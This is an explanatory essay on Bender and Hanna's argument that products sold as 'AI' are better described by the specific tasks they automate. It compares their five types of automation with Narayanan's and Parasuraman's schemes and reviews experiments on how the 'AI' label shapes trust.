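# Automation or intelligence: what the label "AI" hides about the tasks being automated

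## What do Bender and Hanna propose?

In *The AI Con* (May 2025), Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna argue that buyers, journalists and lawmakers would think more clearly if they spoke of automation instead of artificial intelligence (AI) and asked each time exactly what a machine was taking over. AI is a field of research that tries to get computers to do things people do by thinking, such as translating a sentence, recognising a face or planning a route. Companies also use the term as a commercial label for chatbots, camera software, hiring tools and many other products. Bender and Hanna say the label confuses people about these products.

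Automation means having a machine carry out a task, or part of one, that people did or would otherwise do. A task is a piece of work with a stated input, a stated output and some way to tell a good result from a bad one. In transcription, for example, the input is a recording of speech, the output is a transcript, and a listener can check the words. Most products now labeled AI rely on machine learning. Programmers write a procedure that extracts patterns from a collection of examples (the training data) and applies them to new inputs, instead of writing every rule by hand. The result of training is a model. Developers train a large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It answers a prompt by adding one likely word after another. Developers usually adjust it further, for instance using people's ratings of its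 outputs.

The research field has had its own international conference since 1969. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, Bender (2026) describes the field as a collection of separate problems, such as speech, images, planning and theorem proving, each with its own community. Funders have lost patience with the field more than once, and during these "AI winters" researchers often continued with the same problems but stopped calling their work AI.

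Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and a co-author of the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots". Hanna is a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team and now directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Together they started a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in which they read inflated claims about AI aloud and mock them. The book has a similar tone. Bender and Hanna want to make the public "resistant to hype", and they do not pretend to be neutral.

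### The argument in steps

Bender and Hanna write that "AI" does not refer to "a coherent set of technologies". The examples in Bender's encyclopedia article include software that calculates the likely shape of a protein, programs that choose moves in chess or Go, and systems that transcribe speech, recommend films or match photographs of the same face. The article also cites a 1952 paper on recognising spoken digits, which was published before the phrase "artificial intelligence" was coined. Companies that sold transcription, machine translation or robotics mostly did not use the label until the 2010s, when deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses large networks with many layers, became practical and attracted investment.

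In *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) examined a typical definition of AI, from the science committee of the US House of Representatives, as computer systems that can do what would "typically require human intelligence". Bender objected that this wording doesn't explain what a fraud-detection program does, and that no engineer could use it to build a better one. In her encyclopedia article, she also asks whether a system counts as AI if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything people can do. The first definition would include the pocket calculator, while the second would exclude most of what companies sell as AI.

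Bender and Hanna think the label "AI" has spread because of money, rather than because of a common technique or definition. In their view, sellers call a product AI when they stand to profit from the belief that it resembles a person and can do work that requires human judgement, perception or creativity. Their test case is the calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic but is not sold as AI, so high performance alone does not explain the label.

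The calculator example is weaker evidence than Bender and Hanna suggest, because there is also a technical explanation for why calculators aren't called AI. Bender's article quotes criteria from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who ask, among other things, whether developers specified a system's behaviour directly in code or whether it emerged indirectly, for example by learning from examples. Engineers specify everything a calculator does, so by that test it isn't AI, however it is marketed. Bender instead sides with the critic Ali Alkhatib, who argues that such definitions miss the point because what matters is how institutions use the systems on people. But how institutions use the systems and what the systems have in common are different questions, and someone could accept Alkhatib's answer to the first and Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the second.

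Bender and Hanna argue that if people imagine the same "intelligence" behind a photo program's sharpening tool and a chatbot that answers questions on any topic, each looks more impressive than it would alone, and the public becomes readier to let software decide who gets social benefits. In their account, chatbots contribute most to this effect, because people cannot easily read fluent language without imagining someone who meant it. Experiments would have to test whether buyers really reason this way.

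A word can cover very different things without confusing people, as "medicine" covers both aspirin and chemotherapy. The complaint about "AI" therefore depends on the further claim that nothing unites the products. Bender says flatly that they "are all separate systems", purpose-built even where they share components. This is plainly right for a protein program and a film recommender. It is harder to maintain for chatbots, since a single large language model can translate, summarise and write computer code, and Bender herself pointed out in 2023 that people use ChatGPT for translation.

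Bender and Hanna therefore recommend speaking of "automation" and looking at "precisely what is being automated". They identify five types of automation: consequential decisions, classification, recommendation, conversion between formats, and the generation of text and images. Where they need a general term, they keep "AI" but ask readers to imagine scare quotes around it or to substitute something ridiculous. One of their favourites is SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences".

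### Seven questions

Bender had turned the recommendation into a method some nineteen months before the book appeared. On 18 October 2023 she testified to two subcommittees of the House science committee. Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, told the members that talk of automation makes it possible to ask:

- "What is being automated?" A useful answer names a task, with its input and its output.
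- "Who is automating it and why?" The buyer's reasons may differ from the maker's, and a wish to cut staff leads to a different system from a wish to serve more people.
- "Who benefits from that automation?" It need not be the person whom the output concerns.
- "How well does the automation work in its use case that we're considering?" Translation software that copes with a newspaper in a major language can fail badly on an asylum claim in a minority dialect.
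- "Who is being harmed and what recourse do they need?" Bender's concern is that automated systems can multiply a harm and leave no room for discretion.
- "Who has accountability for the functioning of the automated system?" Computer programs cannot take responsibility, she argues, so the answer has to be a person, a company or some other organisation.
- "What existing regulations already apply to the activities where the automation is being used?" Rules on lending or hiring do not lapse because a lender or an employer has bought new software.

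No question on the list is about whether a machine thinks, so the list can be used on software that nobody would call intelligent. *The AI Con* includes one such case. In August 2020, after the pandemic had kept British students from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, thousands received grades from an algorithm whose inputs included the grades of earlier students at the same school. Describing the task as judging one teenager's attainment partly from other teenagers' results makes the unfairness to a strong student at a weak school apparent before anyone has measured accuracy. Students got recourse through protest. After hundreds had demonstrated outside the prime minister's residence, the authorities withdrew the grades and used teachers' assessments.

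### Where the idea comes from

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for "a 2 month, 10 man study" the following summer, which is why some accounts give 1956 as the field's birth. They listed seven topics: automatic computers, programming a computer to use language, networks of artificial neurons, a theory of how much calculation a problem takes, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

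In Bender's view, the name was marketing from the start. She says John McCarthy needed a name that would tie these problems together and appeal to a funder. He also wanted to distance himself from Norbert Wiener, whose neighbouring field of cybernetics dealt with communication and control in machines. Bender and Hanna attribute this to personal differences. McCarthy's search for funding is consistent with Bender's account. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dartmouth workshop*, he had approached the Rockefeller Foundation early in 1955, and in June an official there was unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project.

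The same document can also be read as naming a hypothesis about the mind. McCarthy and his co-authors wrote that the study would proceed from a "conjecture" that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". On this reading, the seven topics, which they called aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem", are ways to test it. Bender replies that calling it a conjecture let them avoid defending it or defining its terms, and that they went on as if learning and intelligence were computable. That is a fair criticism of the rest of the proposal, but researchers who ask for money usually start from something unproven, and these four said openly that theirs was. The two readings are compatible, since a name can state a hypothesis and please a foundation. The document does not support the book's stronger claim that "AI"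 has "always been a marketing term", if that means it was never anything else. The argument about products on sale today does not depend on that claim.

Complaints about the vocabulary soon came from inside the field. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976), himself a working AI researcher, scolded his colleagues for three mistakes, one of which he called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to a piece of a program. A researcher who names the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott advised such a researcher to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could persuade himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

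Fifty years later, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) extended the passage from code to public speech, where companies describe products as "reasoning" or "hallucinating". Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, advise people to describe what someone uses a system to do, and to say what it is "good for" rather than what it is "good at". Their rule is stricter than McDermott's. He would let a programmer use the word "understanding" for G0034 after showing that it does part of what understanding consists in. Bender and Inie hold that even flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. Anyone who thinks that intelligence just is the ability to perform such tasks will disagree, but can still name the task being done.

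In *Artifice and Intelligence*, the legal scholar Emily Tucker (2022) announced that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, which she directs, would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Staff would instead describe as specifically as possible what a technology is and how it works, and would say so when secrecy prevented this. For example, employers use software advertised as able to label workers' emotions, but nobody outside knows how it does this because the sellers treat the method as a trade secret. Staff would also name the companies involved and attribute actions to the people who build and use a system, never to the system itself, so "machine learning" might become "machine training". Tucker's policy is stricter than the approach of Bender and Hanna, who use "machine learning" freely and replace "AI" with another general word,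 "automation". Her rule about secrecy deals with a problem that the seven questions raise but do not solve, which is that outsiders often cannot find out what a product does.

In 2023 Bender presented the argument to policymakers in opening remarks at a virtual roundtable on AI in the workplace and in her House testimony. That December a German magazine published an interview with her whose title translates as "We should rather talk about automation". The book followed in 2025. Williams and Winters (2025) similarly called for accurate definitions of AI systems in policymaking in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for a privacy group and a consumer federation. In her encyclopedia article of June 2026, Bender declines to define AI and instead discusses it under seven headings, as a research field, an approach to cognitive science, a parlour trick, an ideology, and a way to hide labour,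 shift accountability and centralise power. The dispute over the word has become part of a larger dispute over who gains from the idea, but a reader can accept the advice on wording without accepting the rest.

### What they do not claim

Bender and Hanna are not against automation as such. In *Let's call AI something else* (2025), a Creative Good newsletter, the radio host Mark Hurst, who interviewed them, reports their example of the automatic blood-pressure monitor in a doctor's office. It takes over a rote task that needs no human judgement, which gives staff time for more important work. In their book, they accept spell-checkers that catch a real word in the wrong place, and image processing that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look. In her testimony, Bender describes software that keeps a camera focused on the people in a photo as benign. Several of these tools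 use machine learning, so Bender and Hanna do not object to the technique itself. They ask that an application be "well scoped, well tested" and that its developers train it on appropriate data.

Bender and Hanna don't deny that AI is a real research field, though they think poorly of its habits. They also have a low opinion of what many AI products can do, which may be out of date because they were writing the book in late 2024 and the technology changes quickly. But their recommendation about wording doesn't depend on that opinion, since a machine can outperform people and still be automating a task, as a calculator does with arithmetic.

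## What kinds of automated work do they distinguish?

Bender and Hanna's five types of automation offer a starting vocabulary for describing what is being automated. In *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?*, a review of their book, Wilson (2025) shows how the types can be used to name products. Software that sorts images becomes an automated image classifier, and software that turns audio into text becomes automated transcription. Wilson, who runs a laboratory that develops such tools for police work and community safety, jokes that the lab should have had a longer, more literal name, but admits that it followed fashion and kept "AI" in the title.

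### Decision making

Bender and Hanna begin with software that automates consequential decisions about people, such as setting bail, approving loans, screening résumés and allocating social benefits. An automated loan system, for example, takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history. A model that the lender trained on earlier loans turns these into a score, such as a 12% chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender also sets a rule for acting on the score, such as approving below 10%, refusing above 20% and passing the rest to an employee. This rule triggers the payment or the refusal letter.

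People at the lender, not the model, therefore decide which outcome to score and where the limits lie. If they lower the limit for refusal from 20% to 15%, they turn more people away, although the model has not changed. The A-level algorithm of 2020 worked in a similar way. The grade was the score, and the universities' entry conditions were the rule that turned it into a place or a rejection.

A typical mistake is to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it. The lender seldom finds out, because a person without a loan has nothing to repay, whereas a bad loan soon shows up in the accounts. The next model then learns from records that omit mistaken refusals.

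### Classification

A classifier assigns an input to one of a set of categories or matches it to a stored record. A spam filter, for instance, scores how closely an email resembles messages that people have marked as spam. If the score is 0.93 and the cut-off is 0.8, the email goes into the junk folder. Unless the scores separate spam from genuine messages perfectly, lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would catch more spam but also send more genuine messages to the junk folder, and raising it would do the reverse.

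Face matching uses the same idea with a different kind of score. Developers train a model to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To identify a new face, the software computes its list, compares it with every stored list and returns the closest ones. Bender and Hanna mention a family that wants all its photos of Grandma and a government that compares security footage with driver's licence photos. They also count sorting web users for targeted advertising as classification, and in her testimony Bender added systems that purport to detect the sound of gunshots.

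A false face match in a family album is a nuisance, but in a police search it can lead to a wrongful arrest. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a search of 49 million photos had matched his licence photo to a frame from a video of a theft that someone else had committed. Bender and Hanna add that most of the known false matches have involved Black people. A larger database tends to produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 49 million photos would still turn up about 49 innocent people. The software only did the matching, while the detectives made the arrest and did not acknowledge the error until Williams held the printed frame next to his face.

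### Recommendation

A recommender system ranks items for a person based on their past behaviour or that of similar people. Bender and Hanna's examples are social media feeds, Amazon's product suggestions and films on Netflix. Suppose three viewers have rated films from 1 to 5, and Chloe has not seen *Jaws* or *Paddington*.

| Viewer | *Alien* | *Heat* | *Amélie* | *Jaws* | *Paddington* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
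| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? | ? |

On the three films that all of them have rated, Chloe's ratings differ from Ana's by a third of a point on average and from Ben's by 3.3 points. A simple method gives each other viewer a weight of 1 / (1 + average difference), or 0.75 for Ana and 0.23 for Ben, and then takes the weighted average of their ratings. This predicts that Chloe would give *Jaws* 4.3 and *Paddington* 2.7, so the program puts *Jaws* at the top of her list. The calculation uses no information about what happens in either film. Large services do something similar with millions of people, mostly using clicks, purchases and viewing time because few people leave ratings.

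Some recommendation mistakes are easy to spot, such as a month of cartoons after Chloe lets a small nephew use her account for a weekend. Whether other results are mistakes depends on who is judging. A company that tunes its feed to maximise viewing time will count an evening of videos that Chloe regrets as a success. The definition of a task requires that somebody can tell a good result from a bad one, but for recommendation the company and the viewer may disagree about which results are good.

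### Conversion between formats

Bender and Hanna's "Transcription/Translation" type covers software that converts information from one format to another. It includes turning speech into text, one language into another, a photographed number plate into characters, and a selfie into an anime drawing.

Transcription software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. A model estimates which sounds or letters fit these measurements. Many words sound alike, so the software also estimates how likely each sequence of words is and combines the two estimates. (Newer systems often compute both in a single network.) Suppose a doctor says that a patient has a history of hypotension, which is low blood pressure. The sound fits "hypotension" with a probability of 0.6 and "hypertension", high blood pressure, with a probability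 of 0.4. If "hypertension" is ten times as common after the words "a history of", its combined score is nearly seven times as high, and the transcript contains the opposite of what the doctor said. Replacing a correct but rarer word with a common one is a typical mistake in conversion.

Translation software makes comparable mistakes when the source leaves something for the reader to infer. In her encyclopedia article, Bender uses an old example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which the police refuse protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" are the police, so the French pronoun is *elle*, since *la police* is feminine and singular. If the sentence ends with "advocated violence" instead, "they" are the protesters and the translator needs a different pronoun. The English grammar doesn't settle who "they" are, but someone who knows both languages can find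 the error by comparing the translation with the original.

A language model is the component that estimates likely sequences of words. In the Carnegie Council interview *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, Bender calls language models very useful for transcription, machine translation and autocorrect, but she objects to the claim that they understand.

### Text and image generation

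The last type covers systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DALL-E, which produce text or images from a user's description, called a prompt. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", the large language model behind a text generator computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.75 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney". The program picks one of the likely words, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. With these figures, about one run in five would produce "Sydney", and the text after it would be just as fluent as if the answer were right. Many image generators start with random noise and remove a little at a time, using the prompt to guide each step.

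A typical mistake is a well-written but false statement, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Bender told the House subcommittees that ChatGPT's output comes "without any commitment to its contents". She compared it with the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers such as "Signs point to yes". People soon learn to ask the toy only yes-no questions, because its answers don't make sense for other questions. In her view, ChatGPT users likewise phrase their prompts so that they can read a likely continuation of the text as an answer.

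Bender also said that the model's "only task" is to produce a likely next word according to the distributions in its training text. This describes the step the model repeats, but it leaves out that developers later change which words are likely, for instance by training the model on problems whose answers a program can check. A word that is probable in the finished product may have been improbable in the original text, so her description gives little idea of how often the answers will be right.

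Generation differs from conversion mainly in what a user can check the result against. A user can check a transcript against the recording, but a poem has no such source, and checking a factual answer requires looking outside the prompt.

### From six types to five

In her 2023 testimony, Bender listed six types and said there were others. The book leaves out systems that provide "access to human labor" through an application programming interface, the set of commands one program uses to call on another. Her examples were Uber, Lyft and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs such as labelling pictures. She said the interface lets customers treat the workers almost as software components.

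This type fits the question "What is being automated?" awkwardly, because on Uber a person still drives the car. Uber has automated the work of a dispatcher, who matches drivers with passengers, and of whoever used to set the fare. Both fit under recommendation or, since they determine what a driver earns, under decision making. On Mechanical Turk, a person still labels the picture, and the site automates the hiring and the payment. The five types can cover these cases, but they lose the distinction between work done by a model and work done by a person. A customer who sends in a picture and receives a label cannot tell which of the two supplied it. Bender now discusses Mechanical Turk as hidden labour, the work that people do behind products sold as automatic.

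The testimony also classed speech synthesis and writing computer code from a description as translation, though the book uses neither as an example. But Bender also told the subcommittees that for people, writing a program often isn't translation, because they reason about a problem and break it into smaller pieces. "Translation" seems the right word when a programmer converts a working program from one programming language into another, because the original determines what the new version must do. A request for "a booking page for a dentist" specifies very little, leaving out what should happen when two patients want the same appointment and whether patients can cancel. The software fills these gaps with what such pages usually contain, which makes the task much closer to generation, though a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

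Some products do not fit well in either list. A chess program selects a move, but the move does not affect anyone's life. Protein-folding software calculates a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, but calling this conversion is a stretch because scientists did not already know the structure. Robots and driverless cars are missing too. These gaps are not a serious objection, because Bender and Hanna present "several types" and do not say that the list is complete.

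### One product, several types

The overlaps between types are a more serious problem. Bender and Hanna define decision making by its consequences for people and the other four types by their inputs and outputs. A product can therefore count as both decision making and another type, and it can become decision making without any change to its software.

A firm might use a program to screen 400 applicants for a job. The program first extracts the text from the résumés and sorts it into fields such as education and previous employers, which is conversion. A model then scores how closely each applicant resembles the people the firm hired in the past, and a cut-off labels each one "suitable" or "unsuitable", which is classification. If the program also emails a rejection to everyone below the cut-off, the firm has automated a decision. If the firm wants to be able to say that a recruiter decides,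 it can instead have the program list all 400 applicants in order of score, which makes the product a recommender system. But a recruiter with time to read 40 résumés will rarely reach the applicant ranked 230th, who is effectively rejected either way.

Bender's testimony covers both software that makes decisions and software that advises the people who make them. It groups "decision support systems" with decision systems and mentions software that helps officials choose which résumés to look at more closely. The book refers to using computers to automate consequential decisions, and it is less clear whether that includes software that only advises.

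Each step of the screener can fail in a different way. The conversion step may garble a résumé with two columns, so that a job title disappears. The classification step may mark down people with unusual careers because the firm has rarely hired any. Where the rejections go out automatically, nobody is in a position to notice either problem. An applicant who wants to contest the result needs to know which of these happened, but can't learn that from the label "résumé screener" or "AI".

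Medical note-taking software combines conversion with generation. It records a consultation, transcribes it and then drafts a note for the patient's file. Suppose a patient complains of a cough, the doctor listens to her chest without saying anything, and the draft includes the words "lungs clear". The software added those words, which aren't in the transcript, because notes about coughs usually contain them. They may be true. The doctor could catch a misheard word, such as "hypertension" for "hypotension", by playing the recording again. To catch the added finding, she has to compare the draft with the transcript and remember what she heard through the stethoscope. A clinic that tested only the transcription would miss such additions. If an insurer's software later uses the note in denying payment for a treatment, the note also becomes part of an automated decision.

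The types thus describe the steps inside a product better than they describe whole products. It would be tidier to drop decision making from the list and ask separately what the software computes at each step and what happens to someone because of the result. Bender likewise asks separately what is being automated and who is being harmed.

The types distinguish software by how people use its output, not by its inner workings, so a single large model can fall under several types. A spam filter scores two options, a recommender scores thousands of films, and a language model scores tens of thousands of possible next words. One could describe all three as classifiers with different numbers of categories.

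### Narayanan's three groups

Narayanan, in *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the slides of a 2019 talk at MIT, sorted applications by how accurate they can become. He used three groups:

- Perception includes face recognition, speech to text, the identification of songs and medical diagnosis from scans. These tasks have a ground truth, a fact that makes an answer right or wrong. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not.
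- Automating judgement includes spam detection, essay grading, the detection of hate speech and the recommendation of content. Reasonable people disagree about the correct answer, so some error is inevitable.
- Predicting social outcomes includes forecasts of who will commit another crime, do well in a job or become a terrorist. Narayanan called these uses "fundamentally dubious", because the outcome lies in the future.

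His evidence on prediction included a tool that scored defendants on 137 items of information but was no more accurate than a formula using only their age and number of earlier offences.

Bender and Hanna's classification type includes tasks from all of these groups. A face match, a hate-speech label and a "high risk" label for a defendant can all come from a score and a cut-off. For faces, developers can collect more photographs and expect the errors to fall. For hate speech, more examples will not make the people who label them agree with one another. For the defendant, the predicted outcome has not happened yet when the judge has to rule. A buyer who knows only that a product is a classifier can't tell which of these situations applies.

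Automated decision making also includes different kinds of task. One résumé screener might check a document to see whether an applicant holds a nursing licence, while another predicts how well the applicant will perform. Narayanan's example of prediction was software that was said to assess job candidates from their body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, which he called "an elaborate random number generator". Bender and Hanna would put all of these screeners under the same heading, though a reasonable employer might well use the one that checks licences and reject the one that scores videos.

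Narayanan also gives a different reason for worry about each kind of work. He says face recognition and deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of real people) raise ethical concerns because they are so accurate. This fits Bender and Hanna's example of apps that "undress" a person in a photograph, which high school students have used to harass classmates. Better software makes the harm worse. With automated judgement, Narayanan is concerned about fair procedure for people whose posts are taken down by mistake. With social prediction, inaccuracy adds to the harm.

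Narayanan described his breakdown as crude and incomplete, and noted that robotics and game playing were missing. Systems that generate content also fit it poorly. He placed deepfakes under perception because developers create them by having a generating network compete with a perceiving one, though he conceded that they are not purely perception. The slides predate ChatGPT and have no group for chatbots. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead mainly distinguish predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes to support decisions, from generative AI. Collins (2026), in the review *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, finds this distinction useful but would divide predictive AI further, since it includes both simple decision rules and much more complicated statistical models.

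In Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023), Narayanan attributes the difference to the task. People can produce text and images, and generative software does so faster, but it is hard for anyone to predict who will be a good employee. In *A sneak peek into the book*, he and Kapoor say that speech transcription and image generation have a ground truth and social prediction lacks one. That works for transcription, but image generation is an odd example because no single picture is the correct response to a prompt.

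Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim in an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, where they announce an argument that predictive AI "will likely never work". Narayanan was more cautious in the 2019 slides, where he called his view falsifiable and said that contrary evidence would change it. He also observed that penalty points on a driving licence predict accident risk reasonably well, and that simple formulas often beat experts, who judge the same case differently on different days. These observations are a reason not to buy complicated software when a short formula would do as well, but they don't show that predictions about people are worthless. An employer or a court may still do better with a simple formula than with an expert's hunch.

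### Functions and levels

Both lists mostly leave out how much of the work remains with a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a way to describe this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They work in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and the typical user they consider is a pilot or an air traffic controller. They divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

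For decisions, they use a ten-level scale based on 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

On this scale, the version of the résumé screener that displays a ranked list automates analysis almost completely and selection only in part, and the recruiter still writes the rejections. The version that emails everyone below the cut-off automates all four functions to a high degree. An intermediate version, which sends rejections at midnight unless the recruiter intervenes, is at level 6. A vendor could describe any of these as "keeping a human in the loop" or "supporting recruiters", but the levels let us ask which one it is.

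Separating the functions also prevents a confusion described by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose work Bender's encyclopedia article draws on. Suchman argues that advocates of algorithmic warfare confuse how accurately a weapon hits its target with how accurately someone chose that target. In the terms of the 2000 model, carrying out an action well is no evidence of having selected it well.

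The same steps look different under the three schemes:

| Step | Bender and Hanna | Narayanan | Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a consultation into text | Conversion | Perception | Acquiring information |
| Drafting the medical note | Generation | No clear place | No clear place |
| Labelling a post as hate speech | Classification | Judgement | Analysing information |
| Scoring a candidate's future performance | Classification, or part of a decision | Social prediction | Analysing information |
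| Emailing the rejection | Decision making | No clear place | Carrying out an action |

Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They would judge a design first by how it affects the workload, situation awareness and skills of the person using it, and whether that person comes to trust it too much. They would then consider its reliability and the consequences of errors. Bender and Hanna's list does not show that a doctor who uses an automated note-taker has the new task of checking its drafts, which she may do badly when she is tired or when the last fifty drafts were fine.

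Their model largely leaves out the people affected by a system's output, such as a rejected applicant, because it was made for cockpits and control rooms, where the operator's performance matters most. Bender and Hanna put those people first by treating consequential decisions as a separate type. The model also groups together the facts, judgements and forecasts that Narayanan distinguishes, counting them all as analysis.

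Human-factors researchers have disputed how well such models predict behaviour. Replying to a critique by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in practice. They want researchers to study real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial ones. These doubts weaken the scale as a theory of what people will do, but an employer can still use it to write down what the recruiter has to approve and what the program does alone.

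## Does the word "AI" change what people believe about a product?

Sorting software by task is useful whether or not the AI label misleads anyone. But Bender and Hanna's case for dropping the label also includes a psychological claim that researchers can test. The claim has three steps: the label makes a product seem human-like; chatbots lend credibility to unrelated products with the same label, such as a photo program's sharpening tool; and people then accept software that decides who gets social benefits or who is likely to reoffend. Any of these steps could be false even if the others are true. For example, people might see AI as human-like and for that reason not want it to decide who gets benefits.

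### The ELIZA effect

The claim about chatbots rests on the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding or thought to a computer that produces fluent language. It is named after a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. As Bender explains in her encyclopedia article, ELIZA followed simple rules. Some swapped the pronouns in the user's text and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Others looked for a keyword, so if the user typed "everybody", the program could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The best-known version of ELIZA needed almost no knowledge of the world because it imitated a type of psychotherapist who turns patients' statements back into questions.

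Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychologists talked excitedly about using it to give more people access to therapy.

Bender's explanation comes from research on how people understand language. Readers understand a text by working out what a person with certain knowledge and beliefs must have meant by choosing those words. This requires them to imagine an author, which they do out of habit even when a program produced the text. Chatbots encourage the habit by taking turns with the user and using the word "I".

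If Bender is right that the ELIZA effect comes from reading fluent output, renaming ChatGPT an "automated text generator" would do little to weaken it. In her account, the label matters because it lets salespeople "borrow the effect" for products that produce no language.

### Does the label make software seem human?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the label in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* by giving people different names for the same kind of system. In their first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each saw one of ten terms with no further description. They rated how competent they thought the system was and how far they agreed that it had human traits, such as intentions, beliefs and free will.

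In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee named Chris. In one version, a system assigned him a machine part to check, based on data about past breakdowns. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The story called the decision maker by one of six terms or said that it was a manager. These were the average scores:

| Term | Human traits (1 to 5) | Competence (1 to 5) | Trust in evaluating Chris (1 to 7) | Trust in assigning his work (1 to 7) |
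|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Manager | | | 4.61 | 5.38 |

"Artificial intelligence" had the highest score for human traits of all ten terms, at 2.39, though "decision support system" came close with 2.33. "Artificial intelligence" scored 0.57 points higher than "automated system", the replacement Bender and Hanna recommend, and that gap was too large to put down to chance. So the label did make software seem more human, but its score was still below the midpoint of the scale, which means that on average people disagreed that artificial intelligence has a mind of its own.

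The label did not give the same advantage in competence. "Artificial intelligence" scored above "automated system", but "computer program" scored 4.10 and "computer" 4.23. Langer and colleagues also asked whether the system would do better or worse than a person at thirteen tasks, and the term made no significant difference. The estimated gap between "artificial intelligence" and "automated system" was 0.002 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.3. They suspect that the comparison with a person led participants to treat every term as "not a human".

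When the system evaluated Chris, people trusted it least when it was called "artificial intelligence", and significantly less than when it was called an algorithm, a robot or a statistical model. This difference comes from the evaluation story, although Langer and colleagues describe it as an overall one. When the system assigned maintenance work, people trusted it slightly more as "artificial intelligence" than as an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model".

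Participants' trust depended more on the task than on the term used for the software. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, while the largest gap between any two software terms within one story was 1.2 points. However, they took part before ChatGPT was released, and the label may suggest something different to people who now use chatbots.

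Two of AI's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, preferred the name "complex information processing" in 1956, according to the Language Log blog post *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). The post quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks this name would have produced far fewer myths. Langer and colleagues found that dull terms such as "technical system" (1.74) scored low for human traits, which is consistent with his guess.

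### Do human-like descriptions raise trust?

"AI" is one example of anthropomorphic language, wording that attributes human traits to a machine. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), a study Bender worked on, tested the effect of such wording on 954 participants. The researchers invented sixteen products in eight pairs and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. For example, a restaurant app called re-Commender "understands your dining preferences" in the human-like version and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plain one. The human-like descriptions were of four kinds, presenting the product as a thinker, an independent agent, something biological or a partner in conversation.

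Participants saw all eight pairs. In each pair, one randomly chosen product had its human-like description and the other had its plain one. Participants then had to choose between the two products on one or both of these questions: which they would trust more for themselves, and which they thought would give its users better output.

This forced choice separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the product. Suppose 70% of people prefer the restaurant app to a share-trading app, however the researchers describe them. Half the participants see the human-like description on the restaurant app, and 70% of them choose that app. The other half see it on the trading app, and 30% of them choose that one. On average, 50% choose the app with the human-like description, so any consistent departure from 50% is due to the wording.

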